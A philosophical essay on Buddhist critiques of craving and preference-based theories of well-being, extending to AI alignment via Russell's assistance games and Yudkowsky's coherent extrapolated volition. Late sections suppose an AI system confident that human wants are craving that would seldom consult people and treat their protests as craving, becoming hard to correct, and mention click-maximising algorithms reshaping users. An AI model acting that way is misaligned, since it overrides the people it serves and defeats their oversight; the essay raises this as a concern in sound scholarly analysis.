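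A verse by Nāgārjuna, the founder of Madhyamaka, makes a more modest claim. He grants that scratching a sore is pleasant, but says that having no sore is more pleasant, and that the same is true of worldly desires. Readers of *Scratching the sore*, an online essay about the verse, raised two good objections. The first was that scratching an itch can feel much better than never having had it. The author asked in reply who would choose a mild chronic itch for the sake of scratching it. Probably nobody would, but many people skip lunch so that they will enjoy a feast more. The second objection was that music and mathematics can be enjoyable without relieving any suffering. The author suggested that they may relieve boredom or restlessness, but admitted that some enjoyment might be free of craving. Boredom surely explains some concert-going, but if the theory assumes that every pleasure relieves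 some hidden discomfort, no example could count against it.

### If nothing aged or broke

Aśvaghoṣa's prince tells Udāyin that if old age, disease and death did not exist, he too would enjoy the things that please the mind. If medicine abolished all three and machines supplied whatever people wanted, would any of the Buddhist case against craving remain?

In E. B. Cowell's translation, the prince partly takes the remark back in the next verse, saying that even if the beauty of women lasted for ever, delight in the pleasures of desire would not be worthy of a wise man. Harris does not quote this verse and concludes that only impermanence held the prince back. Perhaps the prince means that he would enjoy these pleasures and still think them beneath him. One verse in one translation is not enough to decide what Aśvaghoṣa thought.

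Most of the object-related critique would no longer apply. Another early discourse lists the heat, cold and insect bites that people endure to make a living, and the quarrels that follow once they have some wealth. Abundance would end the hardships and probably many of the quarrels. Harris remarks that Bhaddiya might have slept soundly if invincible magical golems had guarded his treasure, and a sufficiently advanced machine might serve the same purpose. Some losses would remain because they depend on other people. For example, a husband who never ages can still fall in love with someone else, and a kingdom can have only one king.

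Better objects of desire would not answer the subject-related critique. Aśvaghoṣa writes in other verses that pleasures no more satisfy a man full of desires than firewood satisfies a fire, and that such a man would find no relief even in heaven. Harris infers that a room full of eternally beautiful women would be the worst torment for someone who craves. In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha says that a god surrounded by nymphs would not envy human pleasures, and that he himself has a delight surpassing even the god's. Buddhist gods eventually die, so they aren't quite like the people of the imagined future, but early Buddhists had clearly considered far better pleasures than their own and did not think these would cure craving.

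Technology might also change the craving mind. If cravings grow because nervous systems adapt, a drug could perhaps keep g at 1, and the comparison with firewood would no longer apply. The drug would not answer the complaint that people crave something lasting where there are only momentary events, because an Abhidharma philosopher would say that even an ageless body lasts only a moment. But this complaint depends on the doctrine of momentariness. A reader who thinks that one banana can ripen and stay the same banana can also think that an ageless husband really lasts, and that wanting him to is no mistake. A stronger drug might abolish craving altogether, but this would be no objection to the Buddha's advice because it would carry that advice out.

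Conditioned suffering would persist in a different form. People whose health and food came entirely from machines would be like Harris's employee, comfortable for now but dependent on something they don't control. How bad that would be depends on how reliable the machines are.

### Wanting without craving

In *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, part of his book *Buddhadhamma*, the Thai monk P. A. Payutto argues that craving is only one kind of desire. He is answering critics of Buddhism, who often ask how anybody could get anything done, or how a country could develop, without desire. Craving is the wish to get and consume things, or to exist or not exist in some particular way. Wholesome desire, or chanda, is the wish for things to reach their own best state, including the wish for one's own body to be healthy.

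In Payutto's example, Sarah sees a dirty floor, wants it to be clean and sweeps it, and she enjoys both the sweeping and the result. Harry doesn't care about the floor, but his mother has promised him sweets if he sweeps it. He finds the work irritating, his mother has to watch him, and he would skip it if he could get the sweets some other way. Payutto concludes that craving motivates people to avoid effort more often than to make it. He also thinks that craving comes with a sense of a "consumer" or "owner" who is to have the thing, whereas nobody has to own the clean floor for Sarah's wish to come true.

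The Pali word chanda does not reliably mark this distinction. According to Payutto, the commentaries use it for craving, for the wish to act and for the desire for virtuous qualities, and in one discourse the Buddha calls chanda the root of suffering. The story of the floor isn't a reliable test either. When Harry finally eats his sweets, he wants exactly what eating them gives him, and that is still craving on Payutto's definition. Sarah could also crave a clean floor, and if she is furious when her brother walks across it in muddy boots, her wish has probably turned into grasping. Someone who recorded only what people choose could not tell whether Sarah was craving, because she would sweep the floor either way.

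Dharmakīrti instead asked whether a motivation arises from ignorance, such as the false belief that something is permanent or is a self. A doctor might work late because she wants her patients to recover, while assuming that each of them has a lasting self. Payutto would call her desire wholesome, because she wants the patients to be well and isn't trying to gain anything. But if her belief in their selves is part of what moves her, her desire fails Dharmakīrti's test. A preference theorist could therefore count a great many ordinary wishes under Payutto's definition, but hardly any wish of an unawakened person on a strict reading of Dharmakīrti.

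### Wanting to stop wanting

A brahman named Uṇṇābha once asked Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, what the aim of the monks' life was. Ānanda said that it was to abandon desire, and that monks do this partly by developing concentration founded on desire. Access to Insight's *Brahmana Sutta* gives Uṇṇābha's objection, which amounts to this:

1. A monk follows the path in order to abandon desire.
2. He can follow it only if he desires to reach its end.
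3. So as long as he is on the path, he still has a desire to abandon.
4. So the path has no end.

Ānanda asks whether Uṇṇābha had a desire to go to the park before he set out, and whether that desire subsided when he got there. (In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, a later version by the same translator, he is going to the monastery.) Uṇṇābha says yes to both, and agrees that the same is true of his persistence, his intent and his thinking about how to get there. A monk's desire to become an arhat subsides in the same way when he becomes one, and Uṇṇābha accepts that the path does have an end.

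The answer works because the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A monk doesn't have to get rid of his desire for liberation before he is liberated, and he doesn't need a further desire to get rid of it. Ānanda also doesn't rely on a distinction between good and bad desire. The Pali text in Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* uses the same word, *chanda*, for the desire the monk is to abandon and the desire by which he is to abandon it.

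His answer leaves open whether a monk might want liberation in the wrong way. Someone who checks every evening whether he has become an arhat may be craving the goal, and this could keep him from reaching it. Payutto distinguishes craving from wholesome desire to answer critics who conclude that Buddhists must not desire nirvana at all.

It also can't be enough that a desire subsides when a person gets what she wanted, since the leper's itch subsides for a moment whenever he burns his sores. The difference is that walking to the park doesn't leave a man with a stronger desire to go again the next day. The park story is rather encouraging for a desire theorist, since the man's desire ends because he satisfies it, and Buddhists would agree that he is better off.

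### Which desire theories the argument refutes

Harris wrote in 2014 that Buddhists must reject the basic theory, on which satisfying whatever desires one has makes one's life go better. In 2021, Framarin and Harris allowed that a Buddhist could treat every satisfied desire as good in itself and still say that the harms of craving usually outweigh that good. They compare this Buddhist to a hedonist, who can hold that every pleasure is good in itself and still advise against pleasures that lead to greater harm. The two positions are compatible if the 2014 claim is about a person's life on balance and the 2021 claim is about what each satisfaction contributes to it.

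Whether the argument refutes the basic theory therefore depends on which complaint about craving is true. If the only problem with satisfying a craving is that it leads to more craving and to loss, the argument does not refute the theory, because a desire theorist can count the later frustrations against the earlier satisfactions. She would have to give up the advice to satisfy every desire, but she could keep her account of what makes a life go well.

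If people never get what they crave, the theory survives again. On this view, everyone who craves wants a lasting satisfaction that doesn't exist, so the desire theorist should count as frustrated the cravings she used to count as satisfied. She would have to rate most ordinary lives very low, and would then have the same reason as the Buddha to recommend an end to craving. This is an inference from Harris's account of the mistake behind craving, not a conclusion that he draws.

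The basic theory is false only if a person can get exactly what she craves and be no better off for it in any respect. The examples of the leper and the addict make this plausible for cravings that work like an itch. It is much less plausible for an evening at the theatre, which, as Harris concedes, doesn't obviously stir up lust. To extend the argument to the theatre, a Buddhist has to claim that all the pleasures of unawakened people belong to a system of suffering that those people would be better off leaving. The case for leaving is much stronger for someone who expects to be reborn.

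Even if this objection were sound, it would not refute several other versions of desire theory. It does not apply to a theory that counts only non-craving desires, and Harris thinks it does not apply to a suitably restricted informed-desire theory either. A theory based on which whole life a person would prefer is vulnerable only where that preference is itself a craving, such as the craving to go on existing.

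Even the versions of desire theory that survive have a consequence that Buddhists may not like. If only desires matter, suffering is bad for a person only because she wants to be free of it. Harris notes that a Buddhist desire theorist would have to accept that someone without that desire would be no worse off for suffering. He suggests that the theorist could reply that everyone wants to be free of suffering. That is a claim about human psychology, and a single person without that desire would disprove it.

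## The case for keeping preferences as the measure

Neither Buddhist argument directly addresses internalism about well-being, which is one reason desire theorists have for their view. Heathwood takes it from the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Suppose a benefactor gives Ben a lifetime of monastic calm, and Ben fully understands what he has been given but finds it tedious throughout. It is hard to believe that the calm has done him good merely because a theory lists calm as good.

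### What the preference theorist claims

Heathwood adds that desire theory can account for the goods that rival theories emphasize. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they seem good for everyone. If an unusual person had no interest in friendship, it is at least as plausible that friendship wouldn't benefit him as that it would.

Harsanyi called his version the principle of preference autonomy. He rejected hedonism because people often want things other than their own feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and a chess player may want to win, not just to feel like a winner. He also rejected G. E. Moore's view that the good consists of certain valuable mental states, because people want other things too and he saw no way to prove that they should want only those states. He could have asked for the same proof from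 a Buddhist who ranked futures by how serene people are in them.

Harsanyi gave people's actual wants less weight than the word "autonomy" suggests. He accepted that people can want things that are very bad for them, but thought this could only mean that those wants conflict with their own deeper preferences. He therefore counted people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. So a preference theorist can agree with Buddhists that some wants should carry no weight.

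*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that this reasoning, taken to its conclusion, supports happiness rather than informed preferences as the measure. The article objects that preferences include pure concern for others, so some people's good is counted more than once. If Ana wants Ben to do well, his doing well adds to both his score and hers. But a preference theorist could leave out Ana's concern for Ben and still count the chess player's wish to win, which is neither concern for others nor a wish for happiness.

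### Russell's uncertain machines

Stuart Russell applied preferences to AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) through three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The principles are that a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, that it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He opposed the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. For example, algorithms that select social media posts to maximise clicks can learn to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

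Russell's formal model is the assistance game. In the simplest case, one person knows how much she values each outcome, and a machine must maximise that value without knowing it. The machine starts with a probability for each thing she might value and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does. It can allow for her mistakes. In Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), a chess player makes a move that loses the game, and an observer who assumed perfect rationality would wrongly conclude that she wanted to lose. A Buddhist might similarly describe much craving as a mistake by someone who wants to be at ease, though Russell does not discuss Buddhism there.

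The same essay defines human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a gamble whose possible outcomes are entire future histories, so these preferences are much broader than a desire for the next cigarette.

A later description of Russell's proposal and an undated one refer to interests instead of preferences. *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), a prize notice from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes the machine's only objective as furthering "human interests". The Institute for Ethics in AI's undated *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* refers to the "best interests of humans". The difference would matter if Russell had intended it, because a machine could further someone's interests against her preferences. But these are other people's summaries, so they are weak evidence that he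 has changed his mind.

### Persons in the everyday sense

The preference theorist's simplest answer to the no-self doctrine is that her theory requires only persons in the ordinary sense. Parfit likened persons to nations, and economists compare the incomes of France and Spain without first settling what a nation ultimately is. If Ana wishes in March to live by the sea and moves there in June, W(x) can count her wish as long as she is the same person in both months by the standard her bank would use.

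On Das's reading, Vasubandhu accepted everyday statements about persons and pots as true. No classical Buddhist text extends this to claims about whether a future satisfies Ana's preferences, so that step is an inference, but a small one, because "Ana got what she wanted" is as ordinary a statement as one about a pot.

An Abhidharma philosopher could accept all this and still ask why a ranking of futures should be about conventional things when momentary events are ultimately real. Madhyamaka philosophers can't make this objection, because they think events are no more ultimately real than Ana.

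An objection about the purpose of the convention of persons is harder to answer. On one Buddhist account, people are right to keep talking about persons because doing so reduces suffering. Suffering then looks like the more basic measure, and preferences matter only to the extent that attributing them to persons reduces it. The preference theorist can reply that a convention may create claims that hold even when they don't serve its original purpose. Money makes trade easier, for example, but people still owe a debt when paying it doesn't make trade easier for anyone. She can also say that people keep the convention of persons because it helps them get what they want, and that relief from suffering is only one of the things they want. The no-self doctrine doesn't show which side is right.

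Persons in the everyday sense also change their minds. Heathwood imagines someone who wants for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. The philosopher R. M. Hare would count only preferences about the time at which a person has them, so he would exclude the earlier wish to jump. This ought to suit a Buddhist, because it doesn't require anyone to persist from having a preference until it is satisfied. But Heathwood points out that someone who doesn't jump may regret it for years, and Hare's rule ignores that regret too. In everyday terms, one person has the wish, the aversion and the regret, but that doesn't settle how to weigh them.

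### Counting desires without owners

A preference theorist could instead give up persons and count satisfied desires directly:

W(x) = Σ s_j f_j(x)

Here j numbers the desires in a future x instead of the people, s_j is the strength of desire j, and f_j(x) is 1 if x satisfies that desire and −1 if x frustrates it. On a summative theory the total stays the same, because assigning desires to people only groups the terms of the sum. Ana's score of 8 might come from satisfied desires of strength 6 and 4 and a frustrated one of strength 2, and Ben's score of 2 from a satisfied desire of strength 5 and a frustrated one of strength 3. Adding person by person gives 8 + 2 = 10, and adding desire by desire gives 6 + 4 − 2 + 5 − 3 = 10.

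William James held a similar view. In a passage that *Preferences: An Introduction and a Short Bibliography* uses as an epigraph, he asks whether any demand, however slight, ought not "for its own sole sake, to be satisfied". He assumed that every demand belongs to some creature, but he thought the demand itself was the reason to satisfy it. John Rawls takes the opposite view in another epigraph, arguing that in matters of justice the strength of a desire doesn't show that we should satisfy it, just as the strength of a conviction doesn't show that it is true.

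Counting desires without assigning them to owners avoids a well-known difficulty. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, and strongly wanting him to be cured. The stranger is later cured, but Parfit never finds out. It is implausible that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. Someone who counts ownerless desires doesn't have to claim that it does, only that the world is better for containing the satisfied desire.

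But then she has little reason to think the world is better. Internalism, the main argument for desire theory, is about what can be good for a person, and her claim no longer mentions persons. Ownerless suffering was less of a problem for Śāntideva, because pain is plausibly bad because of how it feels, whoever has it. A satisfied desire need not feel like anything, as the example of the cured stranger shows.

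This theory also isn't preference sovereignty. Suppose a planner could replace Ana with someone whose desires were equally strong but easier to satisfy. Ana's objection would count as one more frustrated desire, and enough satisfied desires elsewhere would outweigh it, so no individual's preferences would settle any question. The reply that appeals to everyday persons is preference sovereignty, because it keeps both Ana and her judgment of her own life.

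### Wanting peace of mind

The preference theorist can answer the argument from craving by pointing out that people also want peace of mind. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, argues that everyone has some standing desires for certain feelings and aversions to others. If Ana gets the promotion she craved but is restless within a week, she has satisfied one desire, but her desire to be at ease is still frustrated. Mariqueo-Russell also discusses desires that disappoint people when fulfilled, which he calls the problem of Dead Sea apples. He replies that some desires are conjunctive, meaning that they are for two or more things together. Perhaps Ana wanted both to have the promotion and to enjoy it, in which case she got only half of what she wanted.

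Using preferences as the measure treats calm as one good among others, and each person decides how much it counts. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, repeats James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A preference theorist can say that Freud's last months went better because he refused the drugs, while someone who measured his life only by how little he suffered would have to disagree.

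### A drug that satisfies a desire every morning

Wanting peace of mind doesn't count against every craving. Parfit designed his case of addiction so that the addict suffers very little. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. The desire for an injection becomes unpleasant only if the addict goes without for more than an hour, and the supply never fails.

Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and Ana's wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3. To be generous to that wish, count it again every day as a fresh frustration. After a year, the change in her summative score is

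365 × 10 − 365 × 3 = 2,555

On the summative theory, her life is therefore better with the drug. The numbers are invented, but Parfit argues that any theory of this kind will have the same result if the morning desires are strong enough. Measuring their strength more carefully is unlikely to help. Harsanyi thought that willingness to take risks showed how much a person cares about something, such as when somebody risks his life to escape a despotic government and go to university. But addicts take large risks too, so their desires would also count as strong by this measure.

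Parfit shows that we can't repair the preference view by ignoring every desire a person would rather not have. Someone in great pain intensely wants to be out of that state, and would also rather not have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that great pain can't be bad for her. Another version of the repair counts only desires that a person positively wants to have. Heathwood objects that this leaves out animals, and people who live in the moment and never think about their desires, although their lives can surely go well or badly.

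Parfit preferred to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or part of it considered as a whole. Ana has only two such preferences, and both are against the drug: she would rather not become an addict, and once she is one she would rather be cured. Parfit thought it fair to leave out her morning desires for the drug because she had already taken them into account in deciding which life she preferred.

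Global preferences also matter in a future where people live for a very long time. Parfit compared fifty excellent years with a life that goes on indefinitely but is always just worth living. If an excellent year scores 100 and a dull one scores 1, the dull life's total overtakes the excellent one's in its 5,001st year. Parfit didn't believe the dull life would ever be better, and a theory based on global preferences gives the same result if the person would prefer the fifty years.

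### What this concedes to the Buddhist

A preference theorist who follows Parfit rejects the idea that getting what one wants is always good in itself. On this view, Ana's strong desire for an injection every morning is completely satisfied, but this adds nothing to the value of her life. The Buddha held a similar view about the leper's fire, but the reasons differ. The preference theorist thinks the injections are worthless because Ana would prefer a life without them. If a novelist knew what obsession was like and preferred an obsessed life because she thought it would improve her books, the preference theorist would have to accept her cravings. A Buddhist would still expect them to harm her.

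A preference theorist who gives up the idea of persons also can't appeal to global preferences, because a preference about a whole life needs a person whose life it is. Without persons, the theorist can only add up ownerless desires, as the summative theory allows, and Parfit's drug example refutes that theory. To answer both Buddhist arguments, the preference theorist has to keep persons in the everyday sense and count their global preferences.

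Counting global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole, makes the preference theorist depend more on the person than counting momentary wants does. Wanting a mango now doesn't require many beliefs about oneself, but preferring one whole life to another usually involves a picture of who one is and hopes to be. Payutto's definition of craving includes the wish to exist in some particular way, so a Buddhist may see a global preference for fame as craving on a larger scale. The preference theorist can answer that many people also have a global preference for a calm and generous life, and that she counts it when they do. But if the wish for fame is stronger, she has to give it priority or ask what the person would want if they knew more or had a better character.

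Some people have no global preferences, and Heathwood suggests considering what they would prefer if they had some. He also cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who question whether global preferences should always prevail over local ones. A man who decided at twenty to live only for his work might enjoy every evening he spends with friends, yet regard each one as a lapse. It isn't obvious that his plan is a better guide to what is good for him than his enjoyment of those evenings.

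*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems. It uses "meta-preferences" to limit how far a system may shift a person's beliefs and desires, or shape what she comes to care about. If Ana had a meta-preference against being made dependent, a system that respected it could not inject her with the drug to raise her score. But these meta-preferences only restrict what the system may do. The proposal measures how well her life goes by her "true experienced well-being", which includes objective aspects of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

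### Who else could judge

The authority claim needs a separate defence, because Ana might be wrong about her own good even on the theory of global preferences. Russell says that humans are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not, and asks whose objectives we would pursue if not our own. This argument is about who may decide, and it would hold even if desire theory were false. A preference theorist can add that Ana's mistakes are a reason to consult someone else only if that person would make fewer.

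Imagine an AI system that sees a 60 per cent chance that a month of silent meditation would do Ana good, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do her harm, worth −10. If it enrols her without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks her, and she chooses wrongly with probability e whether the month would help or harm, the expected value is

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

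Asking is better whenever e is below 0.4. Ana doesn't have to be a good judge of meditation, as long as she is wrong less often than the system would be if it went ahead. Russell cites a related result that in assistance games, under suitable assumptions about how a person chooses, a machine uncertain about her preferences never has an incentive to stop her from switching it off.

This reason for asking weakens as the system becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the month would help, enrolling her has an expected value of 9 and asking her has an expected value of 9.5 − 10e, so asking is better only if her error rate, e, is below 5 per cent. A system that was confident that most human wants are craving would seldom ask anyone. If it was wrong, people would find it hard to correct, because it could treat their protests as more craving.

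A machine that has learned what Ana wants can still cause trouble if its beliefs differ from hers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which defends assistance games, notes that a person and a machine with the same tastes may make different decisions because they believe different things about the world. A system that accepted Vasubandhu's view of the self might share Ana's wish for a good life and still plan one she would refuse.

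It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone's judgement has improved. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that two groups of people making moral choices relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have stopped considering all the information, in which case perhaps it should not. Similarly, someone watching Sarah sweep the floor would find it hard to tell whether she craves a clean floor or simply wishes it were clean.

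This is also a difficulty for Russell, whose machine infers preferences from behaviour. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. She also warns that people's actions may reflect their circumstances rather than their values. These findings make behaviour a poor guide to what people want, but they don't identify a better judge. If anything, they count against letting a machine decide from Ana's behaviour alone when it could also ask her.

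Harsanyi offered another consideration, which applies even when an outsider would judge better. He gave free personal choice a value of its own, V. If the best available plan has an outcome worth W₁, he would also permit a plan with an outcome worth W₂, as long as W₂ + V ≥ W₁. Suppose a planner could arrange a life for Ana worth 100, and her own plan is worth 94. She may follow her own plan if choosing for herself is worth at least 6. Harsanyi was objecting to moral rules that would regulate every minute of the day, so applying the formula to an outside planner extends his argument. The formula also protects Ana's choice only up to a point, because a large enough improvement would outweigh V. Someone who believes that she has a right to decide, like the doctor who leaves the smoker to make his own decision, does not need to assign a value to her choice.

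The case for letting Ana judge is weakest when she has a strong craving, because she may then be wrong much more than 40 per cent of the time. But the better judge may be Ana on a calmer day. If she tells a friend on Monday not to bring her cigarettes on Friday, even if she asks for them, the friend who refuses her is following her own instructions. Parfit's reasons for doubting that a young woman can bind herself at age 300 apply only weakly over four days, because Ana on Friday will still have almost all her psychological connections to Ana on Monday.

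## Whether extrapolated volition answers the Buddhist critique

When Ana tells her friend on Monday to refuse her a cigarette on Friday, she puts what she wants when calm above what she will want when craving. Extrapolated volition extends this idea by counting what a person, or humanity, would want after specified improvements in knowledge, thought and character, even if nobody ever makes those improvements. If craving rests on a mistake, as Buddhists think, a good enough extrapolation should remove it, and preferences could remain the measure of a good future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed such a procedure for an extremely powerful AI, and Harris described a Buddhist desire theory that works in a similar way. Connecting the two is an inference, since Yudkowsky wasn't writing about Buddhism, nor Harris about AI.

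### The four clauses

Yudkowsky's paper begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, so handing him box A doesn't help him. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up "farther together". It would then act on whatever they would agree on.

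The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. He stretches "thinking faster" to include thinking more intelligently as well as for longer.

The clause about the people we wish we were goes beyond correcting mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, which he rationalises as a wish to protect others. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred shrank, his earlier plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, based on Fred's own standard rather than a moral rule chosen by the programmers.

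Growing up together means that the AI should predict how people would develop in one another's company, including the social influences that make them kinder, and not "alone in a padded cell". Ideally, the prediction would match what a person would believe after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and then growing up for fifty years, but the AI only has to approximate this.

### Where people agree and where they don't

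People might not agree even after these improvements. Yudkowsky names three things that make a volition hard to act on. Spread is unpredictability about what someone would decide. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. She would readily accept a short-distance wish, need lengthy education and argument to see the point of a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

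Wishes cohere when many people would strongly share them, with little spread or muddle, and strong opposition doesn't cancel them out. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the wish comes from our remote future selves. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Where the predictions diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

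Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present conflicts suggest. He reasoned that the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

Within two days, Eliezer Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete. He had confused a starting procedure, which asks what people would want an AI to do or to become, with a description of a nice place to live. He moved the rules about coherence to the description because they might prevent large improvements if they were part of the starting procedure. AI Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost at once, but this overstates what he wrote. He added only that he might scrap the idea in 2005, and he was still explaining it years later.

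In that later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or be better able to change themselves. The page advises against using coherent extrapolated volition for a first advanced AI but suggests that it might suit a second. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that unenhanced humans should try to build it at all, however long they thought about it.

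The note responds to a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining people's wishes. Everyone bargains, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Since this is worse than nothing, they would give up everything they had to avoid it, and the 1 per cent could take the whole future. Under this method of bargaining, people who want to harm others can have influence far out of proportion to their number. It therefore matters whether extrapolation removes such desires.

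### Harris's informed desires

Harris knew of nobody who had defended a desire theory of Buddhist well-being, and he doesn't defend one himself, arguing only that Buddhists could accept an informed-desire theory if it set a very high standard of information. The theory would count the wishes of someone who deeply understands how ordinary pursuits disappoint. It would exclude the goals that many people organise their lives around because they wrongly expect them to satisfy permanently, as well as desires that arise involuntarily when people mistake passing things for lasting ones. Harris expects that few desires would be left, probably only the commitments to become an arhat or a bodhisattva.

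That list seems too short even by Buddhist standards. An arhat still drinks when he is thirsty, and his desire for water involves no craving or mistake. Harris's theory could presumably count that desire, at least as a means to staying alive and practising.

CEV and Harris's theory differ about why a desire should be left out. The 2004 paper also requires that volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI ignores a desire if the person would want it to. Harris's Buddhist ignores a desire because it rests on an error, whether or not the person would agree to lose it. A Buddhist programmer could try to write this rule into CEV, but Yudkowsky says programmers who use their own criteria of wisdom to decide whose wishes lead are "taking over the world by proxy". He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and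 tries to follow it himself. By this test, a Buddhist who would tell those programmers not to define the answer as Islam should not define it as nirvana either.

### One woman's five desires

Ruth is a poet with a grown-up daughter. She is thirsty and wants a glass of water. She also wants her daughter's life to go well, wants strangers to read her poems if she dies, wants never to die, and wants to ruin a publisher who she believes cheated her. The table applies the four clauses to each desire. The entries are guesses because the results depend on what Ruth is like.

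| Desire | Knew more | Thought faster | Were more the person she wishes she were | Had grown up farther together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Stays, unless the water is unsafe | No change | No change | No change |
| Her daughter's welfare | Stays, but Ruth learns what her daughter actually enjoys | She sees that her advice often backfires | She worries less and interferes less | Her daughter's own view counts for more |
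| Fame after death | Weakens if she learns how few poets last | She notices that she won't be there to enjoy it | Goes only if she is ashamed of wanting it | Depends on whether the people around her admire fame |
| Unending life | Depends on what such a life is like | She considers boredom and the loss of friends | Stays if she is glad to want it | Strengthens if her friends live on too |
| Revenge | Goes if the publisher was honest | She sees what it would cost her | Goes if she wishes she didn't hate him | Probably weakens |

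CEV handles revenge much as a Buddhist would hope. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations over time. But a woman who was proud of being a good hater might keep her hatred under every clause of CEV's definition.

Fame and unending life are harder cases, because none of the clauses clearly counts against them. The Buddha's first sermon names craving for existence as a cause of suffering. Yudkowsky mentions ageing and dying as a rule of nature and says he would prefer its exact opposite. If his extrapolated self still felt this way, his wish would have some weight in CEV, and the Buddhist would have to explain what was missing from the extrapolation.

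### Why knowing more may not be enough

Ruth already knows that she will age and that readers forget most poets. Buddhists blame craving on the mistake of taking passing things for lasting ones, which is not a gap in this sort of knowledge. Harris calls it a deeply rooted tendency, and it works more like a visual illusion. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer.

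Harris also explains that, according to the Buddhist tradition, people can directly observe how things vanish from moment to moment only in advanced meditation. Everyone else has to infer it. An AI that added "everything lasts only a moment" to its model of Ruth's beliefs would give her the inference without changing how she sees the world.

Some wishes disappear when a person learns a fact. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. One of his examples is Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, not knowing that Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred found out, he would stop caring. Ruth's case is different, though a Buddhist might hope that her attachments would also end once she learned that there are no lasting selves. Alfred would stop caring because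 there is nobody in Doggo to be happy, whereas Ruth's daughter can be happy or miserable whether she is a lasting self or a stream of events, so Ruth has no comparable reason to stop caring about her.

CEV can do more than add facts. It could predict fifty years of Ruth's life, which would give her time to meditate, but she would meditate only if she wanted to, and she may not see why she should. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit. He says we can't find out what wisdom is by asking what we would think if we were wiser, because we would already need to know what "wiser" meant. We can only ask what Ruth would call wise if she knew more and thought faster, make her wiser in that sense, and ask her again.

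The result may then depend on where she starts. Let a be the strength of her attachment to fame and long life, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose each round of reflection moves her further towards the side she already favours:

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ² / (aₙ² + (1 − aₙ)²)

Someone who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.31, then 0.16, then 0.04, and soon has almost no attachment. Someone who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96. The rule is invented, and other rules would bring both people to the same level of attachment. But if reflection works at all like this, two people who differ only slightly could go through the same procedure and end up with one accepting the Buddhist argument and the other rejecting it.

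### If informed people agreed with the Buddha

Yudkowsky says that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would find any chain of moral reasoning that would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, although he doesn't expect that one exists. If the Buddhist case against craving turned out to be such an argument, the preference theorist would, by her own standard, have to rank futures much as a Buddhist does.

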